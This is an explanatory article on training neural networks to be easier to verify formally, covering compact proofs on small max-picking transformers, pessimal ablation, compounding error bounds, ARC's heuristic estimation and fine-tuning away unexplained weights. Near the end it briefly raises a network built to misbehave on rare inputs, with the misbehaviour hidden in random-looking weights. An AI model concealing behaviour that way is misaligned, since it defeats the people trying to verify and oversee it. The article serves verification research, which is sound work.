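# Training neural networks to be easier to verify through weight sparsity and noise suppression

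## What it takes to verify a network, and why training matters

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights automatically until the program gives good outputs on a set of examples. Verifying a network means showing, by an argument that others can check, that it has a stated property on every input in a stated class, or that its average score over the class is at least a stated figure. This is hard for networks of any useful size. Much of the research looks for better ways to analyse networks that are already trained. Another line of work changes the training so that the finished network has fewer connections and simpler mechanisms, and more of it can be explained.

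### Weights, layers and what training minimizes

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A layer is a set of neurons that take the same inputs, and a network is a stack of layers, each taking its input from the one before. Without the nonlinear functions, the network would reduce to a single matrix multiplication, and proofs about it would be fairly easy. With ReLUs, each neuron is on for some inputs and off for others, and the number of possible on-off patterns can double with every added neuron.

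Language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what happens next in terms of a residual stream: a running sum at each position in the text, from which every layer takes its input and to which it adds its output. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the update at layer *l* and position *i* as

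$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

Here *h* is the stream, *a* is the contribution of the attention heads, and *f* is the contribution of the feed-forward neurons, also called the MLP. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes how much weight the current token should give to every earlier token, and adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the current stream. The feed-forward neurons work on one position at a time, and a layer typically has four times as many of them as the stream has dimensions. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into a probability for each possible next token.

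Training starts from random weights. It computes a loss, a single number that measures how bad the network's outputs are on the training data. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Training then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats these steps very many times.

The loss in ordinary training depends only on the outputs, so two networks that predict equally well have the same loss, even if one works by a rule that fits on a page and the other spreads the same behaviour over millions of small weights. The loss therefore does not favour the network that is easier to prove things about. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that models with similar training and performance can end up with significantly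 different weights.

### What different guarantees cover

Suppose an image classifier gets 9,900 of 10,000 test images right. If those images are a random sample, this gives a good estimate of its accuracy on similar images, but it doesn't rule out an error on any particular image outside the set. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) distinguishes a test, which checks one input vector, from formal verification, which covers every input in a region.

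The region that verifiers most often work with is a small neighbourhood of one known input. Take an image $x_0$ with the correct label $y_0$ and choose a small radius $\epsilon$. The network is locally robust at $x_0$ if no change of at most $\epsilon$ to each input value alters its answer:

$$\forall x' : \|x' - x_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \arg\max_j f(x')_j = y_0$$

The neighbourhood contains infinitely many points, so nobody can test them all. A verifier instead searches for a counterexample, and if it can show that none exists, the property holds.

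Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, show how far such tools have come. Each task in the competition consists of a network, a property (often local robustness around one image) and a time limit. The largest network in the benchmarks is an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers set by training). Its tasks range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. The vision transformer benchmark uses far smaller networks, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Because full-sized vision transformers are so hard to verify, its designers made these networks shallow and narrow and replaced one standard component with another. They classify only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly. Ladner and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem,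 and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) notes that difficult properties often still cannot be settled with a reasonable amount of computation.

All this work guarantees robustness around only one image at a time. Verifying robustness across the whole input space takes much more computation, because the verifier has to compare pairs of arbitrary inputs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), which proposes a faster method, reports that local tools handle networks with thousands of neurons, while existing global verifiers handled tens at most.

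Gross and colleagues aim at something else again, a guaranteed average score over an entire class of inputs. Their theorems have the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim D}\,[\,f(l, M(t))\,] \ge b$$

where *M* is one particular trained network, *t* an input from the distribution *D*, *l* its correct label, and *f* a scoring rule, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The figure *b* is the bound. If *b* is 0.95, the network answers correctly on at least 95 percent of the inputs, weighted by how likely each one is. No sampling error enters into this.

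A bound on average accuracy does not show which inputs the network gets wrong. In a class of 16.8 million equally likely inputs, 95 percent accuracy allows about 840,000 wrong answers, which is little comfort to someone worried about one rare, disastrous output. Filan raised this worry in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, a March 2025 podcast interview with Gross, the lead researcher on compact proofs. Gross answered that the proofs divide the inputs into cases and bound the worst behaviour within each, so one can give the dangerous cases more weight without changing the method, though the resulting bounds might be much worse.

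Each of these guarantees also requires an exactly specified property, such as "outputs the right class". Nobody can yet specify "never does anything harmful" that precisely. For language models, Gross suggested proving instead that a second model classifies the output as safe on every input up to some length. He does not think anyone should accept this as a definition of safety, but he hopes that a short enough proof of even a weak property would reveal which parts of the model matter for actual safety.

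### Long exact proofs and short empty ones

Gross and colleagues worked with small transformers that output the largest of four numbers, each from a vocabulary of 64, so there are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible input sequences. The simplest way to prove such a network's accuracy is to run it on every sequence and record the results. This brute-force proof gives a perfectly tight bound, the true accuracy, without requiring any understanding of how the network works. It takes about a minute for four positions.

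Each added position multiplies the work by at least 64. Five positions give about 1.07 billion sequences, six give 69 billion, and ten give more than 10^18. With a more realistic vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, four positions give more than 10^18. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) state in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier that treats the model as a black box and must never be wrong needs, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the number of inputs. Any input it skips could be the one on which the property fails.

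At the other extreme is a proof that requires no computation. Accuracy can never be below 0 percent, so "accuracy is at least 0 percent" is true of every network. Researchers call such a bound vacuous. If we run the network on half of the sequences and it gets them all right, we have proved that its accuracy is at least 50 percent. The bound rises in proportion to the computation until it reaches the true accuracy. Gross described this linear relationship to Filan as the baseline for a proof with "no understanding" in it.

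A proof that uses knowledge of the mechanism can beat that baseline by handling many inputs as one case. Suppose the 64 tokens fall into eight groups and the network treats all members of a group alike. Then 8^4 = 4,096 cases cover all 16.8 million sequences. Gross's more modest example for a large language model is that, in almost all contexts, a word's capitalization makes no difference to what the network does, so a proof could merge the different capitalizations.

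Real networks, however, treat the members of a group only nearly alike, and the proof has to cap how much the differences could matter for the least favourable member. If the cap that takes the least computation is loose, the guaranteed score drops, so there is a trade-off between the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound. Gross and colleagues measure length by the computation it takes to run the checking procedure on the network's weights, and tightness by the ratio of the bound to the true score. A compact proof takes far less computation to check than brute force. The effort of finding it does not count, so a proof can be compact even if it took a researcher months of study, or an automated search a huge amount of computing time, to find. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the same two quantities as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism, with the bound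 reflecting the explanation's accuracy and the length of the proof reflecting its simplicity.

Such explanations often take the form of a circuit, which Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define as a part of the network's computation graph whose components are thought to drive the behaviour in question. To test a circuit, researchers ablate the rest of the network, meaning they overwrite its values, and check whether the output stays the same. Overwriting with zeros is the crudest method, because a neuron may never output zero in normal operation, and the test then puts the network in a state that never occurred in training. Average values, or values from other inputs, disturb the network less, but they still test only a finite number of situations. Hadad and colleagues found on image classifiers that tiny changes to the input could make circuits that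 had passed such tests disagree with the full network.

A proof needs the harshest version of ablation, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. It sets everything the explanation leaves out to whichever possible values would lower the score most. The real network's score can't be lower than the score under these values. The drawback is that the proof must assume the worst effect from each of thousands of small weights, even though these effects cancel out in practice.

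### A better analysis or a different network

When a bound is vacuous, one option is to keep the network and look for a better explanation of it. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate this with a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses the activity of many layers at once as a combination of a few entries from a shared dictionary. In principle, a crosscoder yields a compact proof for any model without a person having to work out a new argument each time, but in practice the error terms are too large. For a 33-million-parameter story-writing model, the method gave non-vacuous bounds within individual feed-forward layers but not for the whole model.

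The other option is to change the network. This is already routine for local robustness. Certified training adds a verifier's worst-case estimate to the loss, so that training favours weights for which the estimate is good. One of the two vision transformers in the competition benchmark was trained with a small amount of it. Architecture also matters. Gross pointed out to Filan that the language model DeepSeek-V3 uses only a fraction of its parameters on any one token. Even a brute-force proof should therefore take about as much computation as one for a model of 40 billion parameters, although the full model has between 600 and 700 billion. A weight of exactly zero helps in a similar way, because the connection drops out of every case in the proof. This is part of the appeal of transformers trained with almost all their weights at zero.

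Gross firmly favored changing the network. He said "I don't think that's going to happen" about useful proofs for large deployed models that haven't been trained to be more interpretable. His only exception was a proof that amounts to brute force with a few near-duplicate inputs merged. He was more hopeful about very high-stakes uses, where developers might accept considerable sacrifices and alter the model to fit whatever partial explanation researchers have. He expected this to take a great deal of hard work but saw no fundamental obstacle. He advised developers to fine-tune and simplify a messy system before trying to prove anything about it, rather than committing to deploy it first. They should also extract what understanding they can and perhaps have an AI write a new system from scratch on the same principles. He also thought it would be much easier to prove things about what an AI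 produces, such as the code it writes, than about the AI itself.

This forecast is one researcher's extrapolation from proofs about very small networks. Better tools for finding proofs would not obviously overturn it, because Gross's doubt is about how short a proof can be before its bound becomes vacuous, and better tools cannot find a short proof that does not exist. Altering the network can make a short proof possible, but the altered network must then be the one deployed. A proof about a simplified copy guarantees nothing about the original unless someone also bounds the difference between the two.

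## Why small unexplained weights defeat proofs

Gross and colleagues measured how quickly a guarantee weakens as its proof gets shorter. Their networks were small enough for them to work out the mechanism and compare every guarantee with the true accuracy. Even so, weights that make almost no difference to the answers caused much of the weakening in the shortest proofs.

### A transformer that picks the largest number

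Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, called Max-of-4 networks, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer, one attention head, no feed-forward neurons and about 8,300 weights. Each was trained from a different random start on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5 percent of the possible inputs, but on average the networks got 99.92 percent of all inputs right. The researchers chose a simple task because formal reasoning takes a lot of computation, and they first wanted to find out whether it could beat brute force at all.

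With no feed-forward neurons, the whole calculation fits on one line. Leaving aside some small terms that depend on position, the 64 output scores for an input $t_1, \dots, t_4$ are

$$\text{scores} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \alpha_i\, C_{t_i} + D_{t_4}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{S_{t_4,t_i}/\sqrt{32}}}{\sum_j e^{S_{t_4,t_j}/\sqrt{32}}}$$

*S*, *C* and *D* are 64-by-64 tables, each a product of weight matrices. *S* holds the attention scores, which determine how much attention the last token pays to each token. Each row of *C* holds what the head adds to the output scores when it attends to a given token, and each row of *D* holds what the last token adds to them, bypassing the head. The network's answer is the number with the highest output score.

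In *S*, the attention score depends on the size of the attended token and hardly at all on the last token. Each step up in size adds about 1.24 to the score after the division by √32. Attention is proportional to the exponential of that score, so a 50 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a 49 and about 12 times as much as a 48. The table *C* then copies the attended token by raising its output score by about 22 points more than it raises the average other score. Copying is unreliable for the lowest numbers, roughly 0 to 6, but only about one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of those. To check that position doesn't matter for attention, Gross and colleagues set the position terms in the attention score to zero, and average accuracy went from 99.92 to 99.93 percent.

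They confirmed this account of *S* with a singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into a sum of simpler ones. Each simpler matrix has rank one, meaning that its rows are all multiples of a single row, and its singular value measures its size. The first singular value of *S* averages about 7,800 and the second about 13, and the ratio between them averages about 620. So a single pattern, "larger tokens get more attention", describes *S* almost perfectly, leaving only a tiny unexplained remainder.

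### What a shorter proof costs

Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem, worked out on paper, that a certain program returns a valid lower bound on accuracy for any weights. The second is a record of running that program on one particular network. The theorem doesn't have to be proved again for each new network, so Gross and colleagues could apply all 102 of their strategies to all 151 networks. The theorems assume exact real numbers, but computers round, and they left this gap for later work.

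The brute-force proof takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations. The next shorter proof is the cubic proof, whose length grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It relies on attention taking a weighted average. For a given largest token and last token, if the network answers correctly whenever the other positions hold only copies of the largest token and one further token, then it also answers correctly for any mixture of further tokens, because an average can't be worse than the worst value in it. The program therefore only has to check sequences with at most three distinct tokens. There are at most 64^3 = 262,144 such triples, and the program assumes the least favourable order for each.

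This proof guarantees 95.3 percent accuracy with about 2^25 operations, roughly four million times fewer than brute force. Gross told Filan that it needs only one insight, that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single token, and everything else can count as error. The same strategy guarantees 88.4 percent accuracy in under two minutes on networks that pick the largest of 20 numbers, while brute force would take about 2^148 operations, or 2^70 times the computation used to train the language model GPT-3.

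For a proof to be shorter than cubic length, the program cannot check every triple. Gross and colleagues therefore group all third tokens that are well below the largest one and assume that the head copies whichever of them does the most harm. In the network they studied most closely, "well below" usually means a gap of one to five. Sequences whose second-largest token is closer to the largest than this gap count as wrong answers, which rules out about 6.9 percent of all sequences before any other loss.

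The program must also bound the parts of the network separately, which can make the total bound very loose. Suppose one part adds 10 points to the right answer when the last token is even and nothing when it is odd, while another part does the reverse. The total is always 10, but the two separate minimums add up to 0. To avoid this, the program can move the average effect of the last token from one part to the other before taking the minimums. The sub-cubic proof guarantees 70.2 percent on average with this step and 34.9 percent without it, for the same network and the same number of operations to the nearest power of two.

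The shortest strategies use the rank-one description of *S*, or a similar simplification of *D*, and bound the remainder without calculating it in full. These are the averages over the 151 networks in the latest version of the paper:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2^47 |
| Cubic | 0.953 | 2^25 |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2^21 |
| Low-rank attention | 0.675 | 2^22 |
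| Low-rank attention and direct path | 0.610 | 2^21 |
| Quadratic attention | 0.316 | 2^21 |
| Quadratic attention and direct path | 0.283 | 2^21 |

In the "low-rank" rows, the program may still multiply some of the smaller weight matrices together. In the "quadratic" rows, it does only a fixed amount of work per weight in the parts named. Cruder low-rank proofs do far worse. One that bounds the direct path using only singular values guarantees an accuracy of 0.0000034, or 57 correct sequences out of 16.8 million.

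For networks this small, the proofs in the last four rows take at least as many operations as the sub-cubic proof. They matter because, in a network with billions of weights, a proof that takes a fixed amount of work per weight may be the only feasible kind. The bound falls to about 0.3 for proofs of that kind. Even these proofs multiply out the copying table *C* in full, because Gross and colleagues found no way to handle it with less computation.

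They also tested whether the bounds are loose because the explanation fits the network poorly. Among proofs of the same type and length, networks whose table *S* was closer to rank one got tighter bounds. The relation was clearest for a strategy based on singular values, where closeness to rank one accounted for 41 percent of the variation in the bound. But across all strategies, proofs that used more understanding had looser bounds. These proofs were also shorter, and shortening a proof discards information.

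### Proof as pessimal ablation

By the usual tests, the remainder of *S* does nothing. Gross told Filan he thought that replacing the attention matrix with its rank-one part improves the network's performance. This ordinary ablation is good evidence that the explanation covers what matters, but it can't serve as a step in a proof, because the guarantee has to hold for the real network, which still contains the small numbers in the remainder.

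Pessimal ablation deals with this by assuming the remainder has the worst values it could have. Suppose the attention table *S* is the sum of a main part and a remainder *R*, and no two entries in the same row of *R* differ by more than *r*. In every case it covers, the proof reduces the largest token's lead in attention score by *r*, which is the most that *R* could reduce it. The case counts as correct only if the right answer still wins.

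How good the bound is depends on *r*. For the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the true largest difference within a row is 1.85, once they have taken out the leading patterns from each of the four matrices whose product is *S*. One step in token size is worth about 6.9 on the same scale, so the remainder can shift attention by about a quarter of a step at most. That is harmless for nearly every input. But the way to find the figure of 1.85 is to multiply the four leftover matrices together and look at the result. The ceilings that they could prove by other means were much higher:

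| How to find the ceiling | Ceiling on the remainder | In steps of token size |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out | 1.85 (exact) | 0.3 |
| Multiply out in part, then bound row differences | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Take the largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four matrices | 43 | 6 |
| Bound row differences without multiplying any matrices | 97 | 14 |
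| Multiply the overall sizes (Frobenius norms) of the four matrices | 2,732 | 400 |

With a ceiling of 14 steps, the proof can't rule out that the network attends more to a 37 than to a 50. With a ceiling of 400 steps, it rules out nothing, since the tokens only go up to 63. When Gross and colleagues moved from a ceiling of 5.67 to one of 97 and handled the direct path in the same way, the network's guaranteed accuracy fell from 63.5 to 29.3 percent, even though the weights and the explanation had not changed.

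### How small errors compound

The inequality behind two of those ceilings shows where the slack comes from. Take a product of two matrices *A* and *B*, and let $s_q$ be the difference between the largest and the smallest entry in row *q* of *B*. The difference between the entries in columns *u* and *v* of the product's row *p* is the sum on the left, and it has this ceiling:

$$\sum_{q} A_{pq}\,(B_{qu} - B_{qv}) \;\le\; \sum_{q} |A_{pq}|\; s_q$$

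Positive and negative terms cancel on the left-hand side, but the bars around *A* on the right remove the signs, so every term adds to the total. This makes the right-hand side easy to compute, but it also makes the upper bound too high.

If two matrices of width 1024 have entries of +*e* or −*e* with random signs, each entry of their product is a sum of 1024 terms, each +*e*² or −*e*². A sum of *N* random signs typically has a size of about √*N*, so each entry of the product is typically about 32*e*² in size. A proof that relies only on the original entries being at most *e* in absolute value has to allow for all 1024 terms having the same sign. They would then add up to 1024*e*² in size, which is 32 times the typical value.

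Every further matrix multiplies the typical size by 32*e* and the worst case by 1024*e*. For a product of four matrices, an entry is typically about 32^3 = 32,768 times *e*^4, but could be as large as 1024^3, or about 1.07 billion, times *e*^4. The gap has grown to 32^3, or 32,768. If *e* is 0.01, the typical entry is about 0.0003 and the worst possible entry is about 10.7. In general, for *m* matrices of width *n*, the ratio is

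$$\frac{\text{worst case}}{\text{typical case}} = n^{(m-1)/2}$$

so it grows exponentially with the number of matrices, and the base of the exponential grows with the width. For the small transformers, where the inner width is 32, four matrices give a ratio of about 181. The real ceiling of 97 is about 52 times the true figure of 1.85. (It makes sense that this is less than 181, because 1.85 is the largest difference in a table of 4,096 entries and not a typical one.)

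A set of matrices with only positive entries reaches the worst case exactly, and a check that uses only the sizes of the entries can't distinguish those matrices from random ones. A tighter upper bound requires more information about the signs, from either more computation or a known pattern in the weights. Entries that are exactly zero would help more directly, by removing terms from the worst-case sum.

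Filan objected that one could simply multiply the matrices, since even for a large network this takes far less work than running it on every input. Gross agreed that this is practical for purely linear parts of a network, even with a vocabulary of 50,000. But if there are ReLUs or other nonlinear functions between the matrices, one would have to consider all the ways they might interact, which Filan described, and Gross accepted, as basically equivalent to running the network on every input. The Max-of-4 networks contain no such neurons, so they show the compounding in its mildest form.

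Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases there is no short, humanly understandable description of why small errors fail to add up across layers. The errors may cancel only because there are many of them and they are unrelated. If so, interpreting the same weights better would not yield a shorter proof.

### Structureless noise and what resembles it

Gross and colleagues call such a remainder structureless noise, meaning a part of the weights that has little effect on the outputs and in which nobody can find a describable pattern. The word "noise" can mislead, because these weights are fixed when training ends and are the same on every run. Random noise in the data, such as a wrong label or a grainy photograph, averages out as the sample grows, but collecting more data doesn't change the remainder of a finished network.

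It's harder to tell noise from structure that researchers don't yet understand, since both are left over after the known structure is removed. One test is to replace the leftover with random numbers that have the same statistics. If the leftover has no structure, the replacement should behave like the original. Gross and colleagues did this 100 times for the four leftover matrices behind the attention table. With random entries, the largest row difference in the product averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The real value, 1.85, is about four standard deviations higher, so the leftover matrices have some structure.

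They have a hypothesis about the reason. The errors are larger for larger tokens. When the largest token in a random sequence is a high number, the runner-up is usually further behind, so extra error in the attention scores does less harm. Training may therefore have done less to reduce errors there. This seems plausible, but they don't report testing it. The proof would have been almost as weak if the remainder had been perfectly random. The hidden structure makes the remainder about 40 percent larger than chance would, whereas the upper bound from the usable method that needs the least computation is 52 times too high.

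Another kind of apparent noise comes from other mechanisms that are doing useful work. Networks can store more concepts than they have neurons by representing them as overlapping patterns, which researchers call superposition. A circuit that reads one concept then picks up a little of every other active concept. This interference is noise for that circuit but part of the signal for another. Gross told Filan that it needs different treatment from noise that does nothing anywhere, because pushing it to zero would damage the other circuits. He was advising projects that try to remove the useless noise by fine-tuning.

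Gross illustrates the problem with random directions in a space with many dimensions. Almost all pairs of them are nearly perpendicular, so the interference is small. In 1,024 dimensions, the typical overlap between two random directions is about 1/32 of their length. But guaranteeing that no pair overlaps much requires checking every pair, and 10,000 concepts make about 50 million pairs. Gross thinks a substantially faster check would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science. He suggested choosing the directions by a systematic rule that guarantees a bound on the overlap, which would again mean changing the network.

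### Settling for the typical case

The alternative is to keep the network unchanged and accept a weaker guarantee than a proof. In the example with four matrices, the worst case is 32,768 times the typical case, and the typical case is almost always accurate. An argument that can assume typical behaviour would therefore give a useful answer from information that yields no useful worst-case proof.

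Filan proposed a simple version in which one computes a random sample of entries in the product and checks whether they are small. If 300 random entries are all small, one can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 percent of the entries are large. Gross thought this was a great approach and said he was looking for someone to work on it with, but he had not worked through the details, such as how to combine samples from several paths through a network when the paths share some matrices. Even with the sampling guarantee, a table of 4,096 entries could contain about 41 large ones, and a few might be enough to cause the failure that the proof was meant to exclude.

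The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, has the most developed programme of this kind. It works on heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as independent unless someone gives a reason why they are related. Such an argument gives a best estimate that later arguments can revise. Gross told Filan that one could prove things about the structured parts of a network and use heuristic or sampling arguments for whatever seems random, though he said this was his own view of the idea and not ARC's.

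ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets a concrete standard for these estimates. Suppose that we want the average output of a network *M* over random inputs. Running the network on 1/ε² random inputs gives an estimate with an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. According to ARC's "matching sampling principle", which is a conjecture, there is always an estimator *G* that takes no more time than this, up to a constant factor, and satisfies

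$$\big(G - \mathbb{E}_x[M(x)]\big)^2 \;\le\; \varepsilon^2\, \mathrm{Var}_x[M(x)]$$

while working "mechanistically", that is, by deduction from the network's weights and a short explanation of their structure. (The full statement averages the error over a random part of the input. Otherwise the explanation could just contain the answer.) If a mechanistic estimator finds an output of 1 on a hundred inputs and knows no reason for it, it draws no conclusion about the inputs that it hasn't checked. Sampling would take the hundred as representative.

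Deduction has the greatest advantage over sampling when events are rare. ARC gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million probability. The catastrophe has a probability of 10^-18, so estimating it directly would take about 10^18 samples. Someone who knows the three conditions and knows they are independent can estimate each probability separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply the results. ARC intends to treat a model's rate of catastrophic behaviour as this kind of estimation problem and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

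The strongest result so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026), which studies networks made only of feed-forward layers with random, untrained weights. Its method estimates a network's average output without running the network. It starts from the known bell-shaped distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, how the weights transform the mean, the covariances and some higher-order statistics that measure departures from a bell curve. The mean at the last layer is the estimate of the average output.

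For a network of fixed depth and large width *n*, the method provably reaches a given small error about *n* times faster than sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLUs. At width 256 and equal compute, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight, the most elaborate version of the method did worse than sampling.

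For rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation with a threshold that the network seldom crosses. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, they estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30 percent. That many samples would almost always miss such an event. Their method outperformed every alternative they tried until the events were nearly a hundred times rarer.

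ARC has similar results for several purely mathematical problems. Its *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that compete with sampling when estimating, for example, how often a random logical formula is true.

These results all concern random objects, but the networks that need verifying are trained. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC compares the May result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the inductive step, from random networks to trained ones, to be much harder. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the accuracy guarantees no longer hold once the weights stop being random. They suggest splitting a trained network's weights into a structured part, which training has selected,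 and a random part. In 2025 ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with two layers of weights where only the second is trained. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned as ARC's executive director in 2026, calls the programme "an ambitious bet".

Even complete success would not provide verification in the sense of a checkable argument about one particular network. Wu and colleagues' theorem limits the average error over random weights. For any single network, the estimate may be too high or too low, and the output doesn't show which. By contrast, a pessimal bound may be too low to be useful, but the true accuracy is never below it.

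An estimate of this kind can also mislead if it wrongly assumes that something is random. For example, treating the attention remainder of the Max-of-4 network as random would have given a largest error of about 1.31 instead of 1.85, which is nearly 30 percent too low. That would have done no harm here, but training can favour weights whose small effects reinforce each other, and someone could build a network to misbehave on rare inputs and hide the misbehaviour in numbers that look random. Wu and colleagues expect that handling trained or adversarially chosen networks will require access to the training process that produced the weights.

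ARC's estimator also has to use the explanation without verifying it. In the version of the principle meant for trained networks, an algorithm monitors training and builds the explanation as it goes, using about as much compute as the training itself. ARC does not require the explanation to be checkable, because some true facts about a network, such as that training happened to select an unusually unlucky set of weights, have no short proof. A version with checkable explanations would have to allow the estimator more time, by a factor equal to the size of the network's description, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible in practice. A developer who controls the training run might accept an uncheckable explanation, but a regulator or customer who receives only the finished weights could not confirm the estimate.

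## Deleting or training away what an explanation leaves over

Sampling and heuristic estimates leave the network unchanged but weaken the guarantee. Changing the weights would instead reduce what a worst-case proof has to allow for. In 2024, alongside the Max-of-4 study, Gross and his co-authors suggested that once researchers can explain a model's central behaviour on every part of the input distribution, they could fine-tune the model (train it a little further) against that explanation to remove the unstructured noise. The projects Gross mentioned to Filan had this aim, but no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have fine-tuned a network against an explanation and then proved a better bound for it. The case for the proposal therefore rests on arithmetic and a few related results.

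### Three ways to change the weights

Suppose a weight matrix *W* is the sum of a part *M* that the explanation accounts for and a remainder *R*. The bluntest change is to delete *R*. Gross and colleagues did something close to this when they zeroed the position terms in the attention scores of their Max-of-4 networks, which raised average accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. Accuracy varies more than that between networks (the standard deviation was 0.15 percentage points before the deletion and 0.11 after), so the deletion probably made no real difference. The test was mild, since the average deleted entry was 0.31, a quarter of what one step in token size adds to the attention score. They were also checking the explanation, not trying to shorten a proof.

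Deletion could shorten a proof a good deal. Leaving position aside, the attention table *S* in these networks is a product of four matrices, $E Q K^T E^T$, where *E* holds the vectors for the 64 tokens. If someone replaced the middle part, $QK^T$, with a rank-one matrix $uv^T$, the table would be

$$S = (Eu)(Ev)^T$$

exactly. Two short calculations would then describe the whole table, and there would be no remainder left to bound. Cutting *E* down to rank one instead would wreck the network, because the copying table uses the same *E* to tell the tokens apart.

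A gentler method is to penalize the remainder during fine-tuning. In its simplest form, training would minimize

$$L(W) + \lambda\,\lVert W - M \rVert^2$$

where *L* is the ordinary loss and λ sets the strength of the pull towards *M*. Weight decay, a standard penalty, pulls all weights towards zero, whereas this one acts only on what the explanation leaves out. The remainder shrinks without necessarily vanishing, and the rest of the network can adjust as it does.

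The most drastic option is to replace the trained network with an idealized one whose weights follow the explanation exactly. This can involve more than deleting *R*. For example, if training left a set of numbers nearly equal and the explanation treats them as equal, the idealized network makes them exactly equal.

### How much shrinking is enough

The answer depends on the margin, the right answer's score minus the highest wrong answer's score. Suppose the explained part of a network gives the right answer a lead of 10 units on some input. The remainder typically shifts that lead by 0.5, so the lead stays near 10 and the network answers correctly. But if a short proof can only guarantee that the shift is at most 25, the guaranteed lead is 10 − 25 = −15, and the proof has to count this correct answer as wrong.

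Now suppose fine-tuning shrinks the remainder to a third of its size without changing the explained part. The ceiling drops to 8.3 and the guaranteed lead is 1.7, so the proof succeeds. The network still gives the same answer on this input.

Multiplying all the output scores by three would not help, because the lead would rise to 30 and the ceiling to 75. The ceiling has to fall relative to the lead. This could matter in practice because larger scores make a network that is already right more confident, which lowers its ordinary loss. Fine-tuning could therefore increase the margins without making the network any easier to verify.

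When the ceiling comes from a product of matrices, the reductions from shrinking several of them multiply. Gross and colleagues proved a ceiling of 97 for the attention remainder without multiplying any matrices. It depends on four leftover matrices. Two belong to *E*, which the network needs for copying, but the other two belong to *Q* and *K*, which only affect attention. Shrinking the leftovers of *Q* and *K* fourfold each would cut the ceiling sixteenfold, to about 6, which is less than one step in token size. This estimate is only arithmetic, and it assumes that fine-tuning could shrink them without disturbing anything else.

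### Idealized networks for combining rearrangements

Two studies of slightly harder tasks already use idealized networks, but only as a step in a proof about the trained network. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks, each with one layer of neurons, to combine rearrangements of five objects. The input is a pair of rearrangements, *x* and *y*, and the correct answer is the single rearrangement *xy* that has the same effect as the two combined. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

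According to their explanation, the weights of most neurons come from a small set of vectors, such as five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and the rearrangements only swap vectors within that set. If the weights followed this pattern exactly, the score of a candidate answer *z* would depend only on $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, which expresses how *z* differs from the right answer. The right answer would then have the same lead on all 14,400 inputs, so running the network once would be enough to measure that lead.

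The trained network *f* only approximates this pattern. The checking program therefore builds an idealized network $\tilde f$, computes its lead *M* from one run, and puts a ceiling on the distance between the two networks for each input:

$$L(x,y) = \max_{z \neq xy} |\tilde f(z) - f(z)| + \tilde f(xy) - f(xy)$$

The trained network's lead is at least *M* − *L*, so an input is counted as correct whenever *M* exceeds the upper bound on *L*. If the explanation is mistaken, the idealized network matches the trained one poorly, so the distance between them grows and the lower bound falls, but the guarantee remains true.

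Nearly all the work goes into bounding the distance. Finding the idealized lead takes computation proportional to the number of neurons times 120, while bounding the distance takes the number of neurons times 120² and brute force takes the number of neurons times 120³. The program also has to bound the differences in weights and in neuron activity as though they all lined up in the worst direction, much as in the Max-of-4 proofs. Gross told Filan that "essentially all" of such a proof deals with error terms, and that the techniques for bounding them carried over unchanged from Max-of-4 to this task and to modular addition. That is mildly encouraging, because a penalty designed to shrink those terms might carry over too.

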